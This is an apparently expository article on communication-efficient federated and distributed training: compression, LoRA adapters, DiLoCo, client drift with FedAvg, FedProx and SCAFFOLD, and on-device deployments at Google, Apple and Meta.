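Here $\Delta$ is the client's new update, $\hat{\Delta}$ is what it sends, $e$ is the stored remainder, and $\beta$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes old remainders fade. Lidin and colleagues used $\beta = 0.95$. If a parameter changes a little in the same direction every round, those changes build up in $e$ until they are large enough to send.

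*FedSparQ* (Medjadji, Alawadi and colleagues, 2025) combined sparsification, 16-bit numbers and error feedback. On image-recognition tasks, its clients sent 90% fewer bytes than with FedAvg, with no loss of accuracy. Error feedback suits organisations better than phones, because a phone may not take part again for weeks, and its stored remainder will then have been computed from a much older model.

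Many reported savings cover only one direction. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Learning via Faster Convergence and Compression* (2026) cites methods that compress uploads, downloads or both, but the totals in *MUFFLe* include only uploads. The best method in *MUFFLe*, which the paper introduces, needed 38 MB of uploads instead of 310 MB. If the server still sent the full model each round, uploads and downloads together would fall only from about 620 MB to about 350 MB.

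Compressing downloads can also make the server's and sites' copies of the model drift apart if the server sends only the change in the model. Each site adds a rounded change to its copy, while the server keeps an exact one. In Reddy's simulation, the penalty for rounding to 4 bits grew from 1.8% after 40 rounds to 86% after 640. The penalty disappeared when the server applied the same rounded change to its own copy.

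### Sending only an adapter

Compression alone is not enough for language models with billions of parameters. At 4 bytes per parameter, a model with 1.7 billion takes 6.8 GB, and uploading it at 1 MB/s would take almost two hours. Clients usually fine-tune such models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. *FeDecider* (2026) gives the standard definition. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the change is

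$$\Delta W = BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$. The client trains and sends only $A$ and $B$, known as an adapter, which together have $2dr$ numbers instead of $d^2$. If $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

According to *EcoLoRA* (2025), LoRA trains less than 1% of the parameters that full fine-tuning would, but the adapters of large models are still large. In *Train High, Ship Low* (2026), a rank-64 adapter for the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B takes up 139.5 MB at 16 bits per number. Sending it at 62.5 megabits per second takes about 18 seconds, longer than the 15 seconds of computation between updates. At 1 MB/s, it would take over two minutes.

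Averaging adapters is also less simple than averaging models. With two equally weighted clients, the server wants the average of $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$, but averaging the factors separately gives something else:

$$\frac{B_1 + B_2}{2} \cdot \frac{A_1 + A_2}{2} \neq \frac{B_1A_1 + B_2A_2}{2}$$

The FLoRA method avoids this error by sending every client's pair of factors to all the other clients. *LEAN* (2026) points out that the amount of data sent quickly becomes large. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns and a rank of 64, eight pairs contain as many numbers as the full matrix. With more than eight clients, the server would send less data by sending the full matrix.

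Freezing one factor also solves the problem. If every client has the same $A$, the average of the products is the average of the $B$s multiplied by $A$, so the clients need to send only $B$. But the frozen factor can no longer learn. In *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, Franklin (2026) trained both factors first and froze one when progress slowed. Compared with FLoRA, this cut measured traffic in both directions by 40.5% but raised the loss on held-out data by 0.0063. Freezing the factor from the start gave a loss 0.0182 higher than Franklin's method, so the initial period of training both seems worth the extra traffic.

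*FedLoVA* (Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos, 2026) keeps some of the adapters on the client. Language models are usually fine-tuned with adapters on the query and value projection matrices, and the value adapters converged much faster than the query adapters. Clients train both but share only the value adapters, which reduced communication by a factor of up to 7.8 compared with earlier federated methods.

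### Local steps between data centres

Communication is also a bottleneck for companies that want to train one language model across several data centres. In the standard method, data-parallel training, groups of chips work on different data and exchange gradients at every step, much as clients do in FedSGD. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) replaced this method with a variant of FedAvg.

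In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each worker is a group of chips in one place. Each worker takes 500 local steps with AdamW, a version of Adam, before the workers average their updates. DiLoCo then applies the averaged update to the shared model using Nesterov momentum, a variant of the server momentum used in federated learning. The original FedAvg's plain averaging performed poorly in the DiLoCo tests.

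The main DiLoCo experiment used eight workers and a language model with 150 million parameters, pretrained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way. After another 64,000 steps, or 128 rounds, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better.) Data-parallel training with the same data and computation reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. Spending the same computation on eight times as many consecutive steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. In a separate test, going from 50 local steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

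These models were small. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as models grow, using 30 local steps and carefully tuning both DiLoCo and data-parallel training. The figures below show how much DiLoCo's loss differed from data-parallel training's.

| Parameters | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
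|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of workers and shrinks as the model gets larger. From this trend, the researchers predicted that DiLoCo with two workers would beat data-parallel training above a few billion parameters, and it did at both 4 billion and 10 billion. Total communication fell by a factor of more than 100. Taking 30 local steps between synchronizations accounts for only a factor of 30. The rest apparently comes from DiLoCo also working well with larger minibatches, so that it needs fewer steps.

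DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but its workers still exchange the whole model at once and wait for the result, so they need a fast connection for short periods. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) had workers exchange one part of the model at a time, continue training while the data was in transit, and send 4 bits per number. In simulations with models of 1 to 100 billion parameters, the chips could spend 95% of their time computing with connections of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, compared with 100 to 300 gigabits per second for data-parallel training.

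A later version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), also lets the other workers continue when one fails. It divides the model into 24 parts and exchanges one at every step, so each part has 24 local steps between exchanges. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centres, again with chips computing 95% of the time, data-parallel training needed 198 gigabits per second, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3, and Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needed 0.84. On a 2-billion-parameter model, sending 4-bit updates instead of 16-bit ones raised the loss by 0.09%, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32%. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for data-parallel training.

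The researchers also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across the United States in an actual run. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary, reports connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second and training more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a planned large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

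Lidin and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, on computers that participants contributed in return for rewards. On average, about 24 participants sent updates each round, and a scoring system selected at most 20 of these updates for averaging. Each participant took 30 local steps before sending an update compressed by a factor of 146. At 4 bytes per parameter, compression reduced each update from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Compared with sending a full gradient after every step, local steps and compression together cut traffic by a factor of about 4,400.

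Each round took 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet, communicated for 8.3 minutes per 38 minutes of computation, even though its model was one-seventh the size and its workers took 100 local steps between exchanges. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 80.6 and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3. The two models were trained on different data, so these scores are weak evidence about the training method itself, but they rule out a severe loss of quality.

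When workers already take many local steps, compressing their updates as well seems to be better than adding more steps. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), two workers training a language model with 512 local steps exchanged 23.6 GB and reached a perplexity of 36.37. With 128 local steps and compressed updates, they exchanged 6.7 GB and reached a better perplexity of 35.48. The compressed version exchanged less data in all four comparisons of this kind, with better perplexity in three and slightly worse perplexity in the fourth. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the method that Lidin and colleagues used, also found that sending about 6% of the numbers gave better results than ordinary DiLoCo on a model with 2 billion parameters, 16 workers and 50 local steps.

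Infrequent communication can still make the trained model somewhat worse. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the interval between exchanges during training, and used 73 exchanges where DiLoCo used 100. Its loss of 2.784 was lower than DiLoCo's 2.802 but higher than the 2.723 reached by data-parallel training. *OpenDiLoCo*, which independently reproduced DiLoCo across two continents, found that the method uses computation less efficiently in shorter runs, and concluded that it can't always replace data-parallel training.

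## What goes wrong when clients' data differ

Many of the savings in the last section came from shuffled data, where one client's examples looked much like another's. When the data differ, each client's local steps move its model toward the one that best fits its own data. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) calls this client drift. Some of the drift cancels when the server averages the models, but the rest slows training or makes it settle on the wrong model.

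### Why averaging does not cancel the drift

Two local steps are enough to show the problem. Let $g_k$ be client $k$'s gradient at the model it receives, and let $H_k$ be the curvature of its loss, meaning the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. (With many parameters $H_k$ is a matrix, called the Hessian.) The first step moves the model by $-\eta g_k$. At the new point the gradient is about $g_k - \eta H_k g_k$, so the two steps together move the model by

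$$-\left(2\eta g_k - \eta^2 H_k g_k\right)$$

The server averages these movements. The average of the $g_k$ is the gradient $g$ of the shared loss, so the first term is correct. Two steps on the pooled data would have had $\eta^2 H g$ as the second term, where $H$ is the average curvature. FedAvg has the average of the products instead, and the two differ by

$$\eta^2\left(\overline{H_k g_k} - H g\right)$$

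where the bar means the weighted average over clients. The bracket is the covariance between curvature and gradient across clients. It is zero if all clients have the same curvature, or if a client's curvature has nothing to do with the direction in which it pulls. If the clients with steep losses tend to pull the same way, it is not zero.

At the shared optimum $g = 0$, and FedSGD stops there. FedAvg keeps moving, by $\eta^2\,\overline{H_k g_k}$.

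With $u$ local steps, the useful term grows to $u\eta g$ and the coefficient of the second term grows to $\eta^2 u(u-1)/2$. The bias relative to the progress made is therefore proportional to $(u-1)\eta$, so it increases with both the number of local steps and the learning rate.

### A worked example

Suppose two clients have equal weight. Client A's loss is $(w-4)^2/2$, which is lowest at 4, and client B's is $2w^2$, which is lowest at 0. The losses have curvatures of 1 and 4. The gradient of the shared loss is $(5w-4)/2$, so the true optimum is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, each local step moves A's model a tenth of the remaining distance to 4 and B's model four tenths of the remaining distance to 0.

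If a round starts at the optimum, the first step takes A to 1.12 and B to 0.48, and the average is still 0.8. The second step takes A to 1.408 and B to 0.288, and the average becomes 0.848. The average moves toward A because B's gradient falls quickly as B approaches 0, so B's second step is much shorter than its first, while A's is almost as long as its first.

After $u$ local steps, A's distance from 4 has shrunk by a factor of $0.9^u$ and B's distance from 0 by $0.6^u$. Setting the averaged model equal to the one the clients received gives the point where FedAvg settles:

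$$w = \frac{4\,(1-0.9^u)}{(1-0.9^u) + (1-0.6^u)}$$

The last column below shows how much of the distance to that point remains after each round.

| Local steps per round | Settles at | Shared loss there | Distance left after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (FedSGD) | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 3.43 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 3.97 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

With more local steps, FedAvg converges in fewer rounds but to a worse point. With unlimited steps, each client reaches its own optimum, and the server averages those optima, 4 and 0. If training starts at $w = 4$, FedAvg with five local steps is closer to the true optimum than FedSGD for the first six rounds, and FedSGD is closer from the seventh onward, so an engineer who stopped after five rounds would see only FedAvg's advantage.

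Sun and Tao (2026) note in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning* that averaged updates can move the model away from a stationary point of the shared loss (where its gradient is zero). With five local steps, that happens here at every $w$ between 0.8 and 1.23.

In *FedSplit*, Pathak and Wainwright (2020) proved that the problem is general. With more than one local step, FedAvg settles where the gradients along the clients' local paths add up to zero. This point usually differs from the optimum, where the clients' gradients at the shared model add up to zero. The proof assumes full gradients and participation by every client, so neither minibatch noise nor absent clients can be the cause. FedAvg settles at the optimum if all clients' losses are lowest at the same point, but Pathak and Wainwright consider this unrealistic because such clients would have little reason to train together.

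### What happens on handwritten digits

To test FedAvg on very uneven data, McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients. Most clients had images of only two of the ten digits. The convolutional network, cohort size and target accuracy were the same as in the test with shuffled images.

FedSGD needed 483 rounds. FedAvg needed 1,000, about twice as many, with five full-batch local steps, and it was still slower than FedSGD with 12 or 20 local steps. It needed 350 rounds with 60 steps (one epoch on minibatches of 10) and 173 with 1,200. The best speed-up was therefore a factor of 2.8, compared with 35 on shuffled data. But it took more computation, because each client in a cohort made 20 passes over its data per round, or 3,460 over the whole run, compared with 483 for FedSGD. The smaller network's best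 speed-up was slightly higher, at 3.7.

McMahan and colleagues took these results as strong evidence of robustness, since averaging models trained on different pairs of digits might have failed altogether. That seems fair if robustness means only that training doesn't break down, but a factor of 2.8 is a modest gain for seven times the computation.

Uneven data also makes larger cohorts more useful, because with two digits per client and one client per round, the model trains on only two digits at a time. Using all 100 clients in each round instead cut the number of rounds the smaller network needed from 3,275 to 380, a factor of 8.6. On shuffled digits, the same change cut rounds by a factor of 4.5.

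McMahan and colleagues found that very long local training can make FedAvg level off or diverge on the Shakespeare task, and suggested reducing the local work as training proceeds. They saw no such harm with the convolutional network on MNIST. Uneven data is also not always a handicap, as the Shakespeare results in the last section showed.

To vary how much clients' data differed, Karimireddy and colleagues divided the EMNIST characters among 100 clients, shuffling some fraction of the data and sorting the rest by label. Twenty clients took part in each round, and one epoch was five local steps. The table shows how many rounds logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss, needed to reach 50% accuracy.

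| | Sorted | 10% shuffled | Fully shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| FedAvg, 1 epoch | 258 | 74 | 83 |
| FedAvg, 5 epochs | 428 | 34 | 10 |
| FedAvg, 10 epochs | 711 | 25 | 6 |
| FedAvg, 20 epochs | over 1,000 | 18 | 4 |

On fully sorted data, more local work makes FedAvg steadily slower, as the worked example suggests. Shuffling a tenth of the data reverses this pattern, and 20 local epochs goes from the worst setting to the best. Results on fully sorted data are therefore a poor guide to how FedAvg performs when clients' data overlap even a little.

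### What the theorems guarantee

Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, gave the first guarantee that covered both non-IID data and partial participation. They proved that the expected gap between FedAvg's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the total number of local steps each client takes. The proof makes four assumptions:

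- Each client's loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as the parameters.
- Each client's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere.
- The variance of client $k$'s minibatch gradients is at most $\sigma_k^2$.
- The average squared length of those gradients is at most $G^2$.

Neural networks break the assumption of strong convexity, so the theorem does not cover them. When every client takes part, the constant in front of $1/T$ grows with

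$$\sum_k p_k^2\sigma_k^2 + 6L\Gamma + 8(u-1)^2G^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the client's weight, $n_k/n$, and $\Gamma$ measures how much the clients differ. It is the lowest shared loss minus the average of the lowest losses the clients could reach separately. In the two-client example that is $3.2 - 0 = 3.2$. The last term is the error that local steps add. Because of it, the number of rounds in the bound first falls and then rises as $u$ increases, so a moderate number of local steps is best. Li, Yang and colleagues saw this pattern on their unbalanced datasets but not on a balanced version of MNIST with two digits per client, and they did not explain the exception.

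The proof also requires a learning rate that shrinks during training, which reflects a limit of FedAvg itself. The paper constructs a regression problem where any small fixed rate leaves FedAvg at a distance of at least order $(u-1)\eta$ from the optimum, even with full gradients. The same factor appears in the derivation above. In the two-client example with five local steps, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the settling point from 1.23 to 0.84. But the share of the distance to the settling point that remains after each round rises from 0.33 to 0.88, which loses much of the benefit of local steps.

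The clients' learning rate has to shrink. Reddi and colleagues point out that reducing the server's rate alone does not make their adaptive methods converge, and that carefully tuning both rates reduces the effect of differing data but does not remove it. *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods* (2020) proves that, for quadratic losses, choosing the clients' rate involves a trade-off between final accuracy and early speed, and reports the same trade-off in experiments on non-convex losses.

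### Local steps against larger batches

Even if FedAvg (which theorists call local SGD) is guaranteed to converge, its local steps may not help. The fair comparison is with minibatch SGD, in which each client computes as many minibatch gradients as in FedAvg, but all at the model the server sent. The server averages these gradients and takes one step. This requires the same computation and communication as FedAvg, but clients can't drift because they don't update the model locally.

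When Woodworth and colleagues compared local SGD with minibatch SGD in *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning* (2020), no published analysis had shown local SGD to be even as good when clients' data differ. *The Minimax Complexity of Distributed Optimization* (2021) proves that local SGD can beat minibatch SGD if the clients differ very little, and that otherwise minibatch SGD beats it in the worst case. Local SGD also did worse in an experiment, unless the clients' data was very similar and they took many local steps. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones by logistic regression, with 25 clients that each had one even digit and one odd digit.

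Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound on FedAvg's error that no choice of settings can beat. Even with full gradients and every client taking part, FedAvg's error on some strongly convex losses is at least of order $1/R^2$ after $R$ rounds. Ordinary gradient descent on such losses cuts its error by a fixed factor every round, which is eventually much faster.

The most precise results so far are in Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, which covers all smooth convex losses, including those that are not strongly convex. Let $D$ be the distance from the starting model to the optimum. Without minibatch noise, and leaving out constant factors, minibatch SGD has an error of

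$$\frac{LD^2}{R}$$

after $R$ rounds, while the error of local SGD is at most

$$\frac{LD^2}{uR} + \frac{(L\tau^2)^{1/3}D^2}{R^{2/3}} + \frac{(L\zeta^2D^4)^{1/3}}{R^{2/3}}$$

The first term shows the benefit of local steps, which count as real steps and divide the error by $u$. The other two terms show the error caused by differing data, which more local steps do not reduce. In these two terms, $\tau$ measures how much the clients' curvatures differ, and $\zeta$ measures how much their gradients differ at the shared optimum.

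Local SGD does better if $u$ is large, $\tau$ is below about $L/\sqrt{R}$, and $\zeta$ is below about $LD/\sqrt{R}$. The clients' curvatures can differ by up to about $L/10$ in a run of 100 rounds, and by up to about $L/100$ in a run of 10,000. Local steps therefore suit short runs to moderate accuracy better than long runs to a precise optimum, which is consistent with the worked example.

Earlier proofs in favour of local SGD assumed a fixed limit on how far any client's gradient could be from the average at any point. Patel and colleagues note that for quadratic losses, this assumption requires all clients to have the same curvature. The two-client example violates it, because the gradients differ by $3w + 4$, which has no limit as $w$ grows. The new theorem needs only similar curvature and a limit on how far the gradients differ at the optimum. Patel and colleagues also proved lower bounds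 that nearly match the theorem, so better proofs can't improve its guarantee much for convex losses.

One of the lower bounds shows that averaging can be biased even when the clients' losses have the same curvature as each other at every point. In its example, two clients share a bowl-shaped loss that is flatter on the left than on the right, except that the data tilts it left for one client and right for the other. The model that drifts left moves further before the bowl's slope offsets the tilt, so the average ends up left of the true optimum.

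### Holding clients back with FedProx

If clients wander too far, one remedy is to hold them near the model they received. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed FedProx, in which client $k$ minimises

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$$

The added term contributes $\mu(w - w_t)$ to the gradient, which pulls the client's model back toward $w_t$ more strongly the further it moves away. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, which the version of FedAvg it was compared with discarded. Messages stay the same size, and the main drawback is having to tune $\mu$.

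FedProx reduces the bias, but Pathak and Wainwright proved that it too generally settles at the wrong point. If the two clients in the example minimise their FedProx losses exactly, they settle at 1.54 with $\mu = 1$, and each round leaves 0.35 of the remaining distance to that point. With $\mu = 10$ they settle at 0.97, but each round leaves 0.81 of the distance. Plain FedSGD is both more accurate and faster than FedProx with $\mu = 10$. *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) gives an example in which FedProx reaches the true solution only if its step size, the counterpart of $1/\mu$, shrinks to zero.

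Li, Sahu and colleagues reported that FedProx raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on average in highly heterogeneous settings. Some of that gain probably has little to do with drift, because in their simulations up to 90% of the selected devices were too slow to finish, and FedAvg discarded their work. The researchers also tuned FedAvg's learning rate with one local epoch and then used it with 20. A smaller rate would have reduced drift without FedProx's added term.

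Karimireddy and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and found FedProx slower than FedAvg throughout. With 10% of the data shuffled, FedProx needed at least 794 rounds, while FedAvg needed 18. They fixed $\mu$ at 1 and acknowledged that tuning it might help. Li, Sahu and colleagues also found that FedProx's added term can slow training on IID data, and their theory does not show FedProx converging faster than SGD without local steps.

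### Correcting the direction with SCAFFOLD

SCAFFOLD, Karimireddy and colleagues' own method, changes the direction of each local step instead of its length. Client $k$ keeps a vector $c_k$, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server keeps $c$, an estimate of the average gradient over all clients. These vectors are called control variates. Each local step becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(g_k(w) - c_k + c\right)$$

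Subtracting $c_k$ removes the direction specific to the client, and adding $c$ replaces it with the shared direction. After its last local step, the client sets $c_k$ to the average of the gradients it has just computed and sends the change in $c_k$ to the server along with its model update.

In the two-client example, the gradients at the optimum, 0.8, are $-3.2$ for A and $3.2$ for B. Once $c_A$ and $c_B$ equal those values, $c$ is 0, and A's corrected gradient at the optimum is $-3.2 + 3.2 + 0 = 0$. B's is also zero, so neither client moves, however many local steps it takes. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes these control variates as ideal because they make every client move toward the same optimum.

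Karimireddy and colleagues proved that SCAFFOLD converges however much the clients differ, in about as many rounds as minibatch SGD when all clients take part. For quadratic losses, it needs fewer rounds than minibatch SGD if the clients' curvatures are similar. The best number of local steps is then about $L/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest difference between a client's curvature and the average.

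SCAFFOLD needs more communication per round and more storage than FedAvg. The server sends $c$ along with the model, and each client sends the change in $c_k$ along with its update, so each round sends twice as many bytes in each direction. On fully sorted EMNIST data, SCAFFOLD needed 77 rounds at best and FedAvg 258, so SCAFFOLD still sent fewer bytes in total. With 10% of the data shuffled, SCAFFOLD needed 11 rounds at best and FedAvg 18, so SCAFFOLD's uploads were equivalent to 22 copies of the model and FedAvg's to 18.

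Clients must also keep $c_k$ between rounds, which is a bad fit for phones that rarely take part. In McMahan and colleagues' largest experiment, most clients had never taken part by the time the model reached its target. A phone taking part for the first time has no estimate of its own gradient to subtract. For this reason, the number of rounds in SCAFFOLD's guarantee includes the number of clients divided by the cohort size. That would be 2,500 rounds with the experiment's 500,000 clients and cohorts of 200, whereas FedAvg reached the target in 35. SCAFFOLD makes more sense for a few hospitals that take part in every round.

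### Why FedAvg often works better than the theory predicts

Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, argue that worst-case theory is misleading about real federated data. FedAvg performs well on many such tasks, and they cite experiments by Reddi and colleagues in which SCAFFOLD performed about as well as FedAvg on realistic datasets. Because SCAFFOLD removes drift, it should have clearly outperformed FedAvg if drift were a serious problem on those datasets.

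Their explanation is that the usual proofs measure how far each client's update is off and then average the sizes of these errors. What affects the shared model is the size of the average error, which can be tiny if the clients err in different directions. They therefore propose a different measure, the average drift at the optimum. Every client starts from the shared optimum $w^*$ and takes $u$ local steps to reach a model $w_k$, and the measure is

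$$\rho = \left\lVert \sum_k p_k\,\frac{w^* - w_k}{\eta u} \right\rVert$$

For two steps in the worked example, the average model moves by 0.048, so $\rho$ is $0.048/0.2 = 0.24$.

Wang and colleagues also describe a case in which $\rho$ vanishes. The clients fit a linear model, and their labels all come from the same rule plus random noise, though their inputs may differ greatly. At the optimum, each client's gradient comes only from its noise, and the curvature of its loss comes only from its inputs. The gradient and curvature are therefore unrelated, and their covariance tends to zero as the number of clients grows. More local steps then lead to the right answer faster, even though the clients' gradients may differ enormously.

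They then measured $\rho$ on two datasets divided by real users: handwritten characters grouped by writer, and Stack Overflow posts used for next-word prediction. $\rho$ stayed close to zero as they increased the number of local steps. On the handwriting data, they also checked models partway through training, after 50 and 100 rounds, and found that the standard bound was about ten times the actual bias.

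This is good evidence that the usual bounds are too pessimistic for such data, but engineers can't use $\rho$ to predict whether FedAvg will work, because calculating it requires a model close to the optimum, which they have only after training. The accompanying theorem assumes strong convexity, and its error includes a term in $\rho^2$ that more rounds do not reduce.

The worst-case results remain correct, and the experiments on sorted digits show that training on real images can come close to the worst case. The disagreement is mostly about which data is typical. Sorting by label gives clients conflicting objectives, whereas people who write the same language with different habits may need similar models. Wang and colleagues' two datasets support that view for handwriting and text, but they provide little evidence about hospitals whose patients differ systematically.

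Convex theory may also overestimate how much differences in clients' data hurt FedAvg when it trains neural networks. When Karimireddy and colleagues trained a small network on fully sorted EMNIST data, FedAvg with five local epochs reached 78.7% accuracy within 1,000 rounds, compared with 76.6% for FedSGD and 80.1% for SCAFFOLD. FedSGD had done better than FedAvg with logistic regression on the same data. They warned against drawing conclusions without much larger experiments.

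Missing the exact optimum may also matter less than it seems. The training loss only approximates performance on new data, and its minimum is slightly off because the training data is limited. In a simulation with 25 clients and 500 examples each, *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) found that neither FedAvg nor FedProx reached a stationary point of the training loss, but both still estimated the underlying function accurately. Sun and Tao cite published image-recognition experiments in which a smaller discrepancy between clients coincided with lower accuracy, so a correction that reduces drift still has to be evaluated on test data.

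When the average drift is large, Wang and colleagues suggest training personalised models instead of looking for a better optimiser. In the worked example, even the best shared model has a loss of 3.2, while each client could reach zero with its own model.

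## Running it on phones and connected devices

Most of the experiments so far were simulations in which every client the server picked took part and finished its work. On a real phone, training stops when the owner unplugs it, starts using it or leaves the wi-fi. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built to run FedAvg under these conditions. At the time, it served about 10 million phones a day.

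### One round on Google's phones

An app such as the keyboard stores training examples on the phone and schedules periodic training jobs through Android. Android starts a job only when the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, usually Wi-Fi. If any of these conditions stops holding, the job ends and the phone drops out of the round.

The phone first reports to the server that it is ready. Tens of thousands of phones may do this in the same period, and the server picks a few hundred at random as the cohort. It tells the others when to try again. The server spreads these times out in a large population so that the phones don't all connect at once, but bunches them together in a small one so that enough phones connect together to form a cohort.

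Each phone in the cohort then downloads the current model and a plan, a file that specifies which examples to use, how to batch them and how many epochs to run. The plan is about as large as the model, so phones download more than they upload. After training, each phone uploads its update, and the server adds it to a running sum. Once enough phones have reported, the server updates the model and closes the round. If too few report before the time limit, the server abandons the round and leaves the model unchanged.

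On average, 6% to 10% of phones dropped out because of errors, lost connections or a change in conditions. The server therefore usually selects 30% more phones than it needs and ignores the slowest. In the logs for one population, 75% of training sessions ended with an accepted update, 22% finished but reported too late, and 2% stopped partway. Most of this waste is deliberate, because when the server selects 130 phones to get 100 updates, 23% of those selected are surplus even if no phone fails.

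Google used this system to train a model with 1.4 million parameters to predict the next word. Training took 3,000 rounds over five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million people. The model's first suggestion was correct 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for an older model based on counts of short word sequences. Training took about seven times as long as it would have in a data centre.

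Looking back in 2024, Daly and colleagues called this kind of training "often possible but seldom easy". They attributed much of the difficulty to the points where the system has to wait for a group of phones. Each wait needs a time limit and a minimum number of phones. Rounds miss these limits even in normal operation, so engineers can't easily tell a fault from an ordinary timeout. A small change elsewhere can also push a round just below its minimum and make it fail completely.

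### What Google and Apple have trained

Besides next-word prediction, Google has used federated learning for emoji suggestions in Gboard, text selection on Android, suggested replies in its Messages app, and wake-phrase detection for a voice assistant.

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) reports that Apple has trained its wake-phrase detector and a predictive keyboard this way. Apple sets the same conditions as Google, but also requires that owners have opted in to data collection. Its server publishes a list of tasks, each with a probability, instead of assembling a cohort. Every eligible phone uses those probabilities to decide at random whether to run a task. The phones can report at different times, and the server averages the updates once it has enough.

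Some of Apple's federated work uses methods other than FedAvg. To personalise news, Apple had phones try different values for 6 to 11 settings of the recommendation algorithm and report only how well each combination predicted what their owners read. The best settings raised daily article views by about 2%.

### Training without rounds

Meta removed rounds altogether. In *Papaya*, Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trained a next-word prediction model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. Training time varied across phones by a factor of more than 100. When the server waited for all 1,000 phones in a cohort, a round took 21 times as long as the average phone needed.

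In Papaya's asynchronous mode, a new phone starts training as soon as another finishes, and the server updates the model each time it has received a fixed number of updates, typically 100. Some updates come from phones that started with an older version of the model, and the server weights them according to how out of date they are. With the largest numbers of phones training at once, asynchronous training reached the target loss about five times as fast as training in rounds, with about an eighth of the uploads.

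Huba and colleagues also measured what happens when the server ignores slow phones, as Google's does. The table shows perplexity on test data after a million client updates.

| Method | All phones | Phones with the most data (99th percentile) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, waiting for slow phones | 68.4 | 47.8 | 130.6 |
| Rounds, ignoring the slowest | 73.0 | 73.2 | 18.6 |
| Asynchronous | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18.3 |

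Ignoring the slowest phones made training seven times as fast but raised perplexity by 53% for the people with the most data. Their phones are often slow because they have more examples to process, so the server tends to discard the updates computed from the most text. Asynchronous training avoids this bias, and its lower perplexity is probably also due to more frequent changes to the model.

### Phones that never contribute

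A system based on rounds can miss many of the phones that are able to train. In their 2026 paper, Daly and colleagues report Google's figures for a Japanese keyboard model that trained on phones for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with cohorts of 6,500. During that time, 35.5 million phones met the conditions for training at least once, but the rounds had only 19.5 million places in total.

| Outcome | Phones | Share |
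|---|---|---|
| Contributed to the model | 8.5 million | 24% |
| Never received a task | 20.5 million | 58% |
| Received a task but never finished one | 6.5 million | 18% |

The quarter of phones that contributed was not a random sample. A phone that is available every night has many more chances to be selected than one available once a week. A phone that charges at an unpopular hour also has better odds, because fewer other phones are available then. Cohorts of 6,500 over 3,000 rounds make 19.5 million contributions, an average of 2.3 per contributing phone, so many phones contributed repeatedly while 20.5 million never did.

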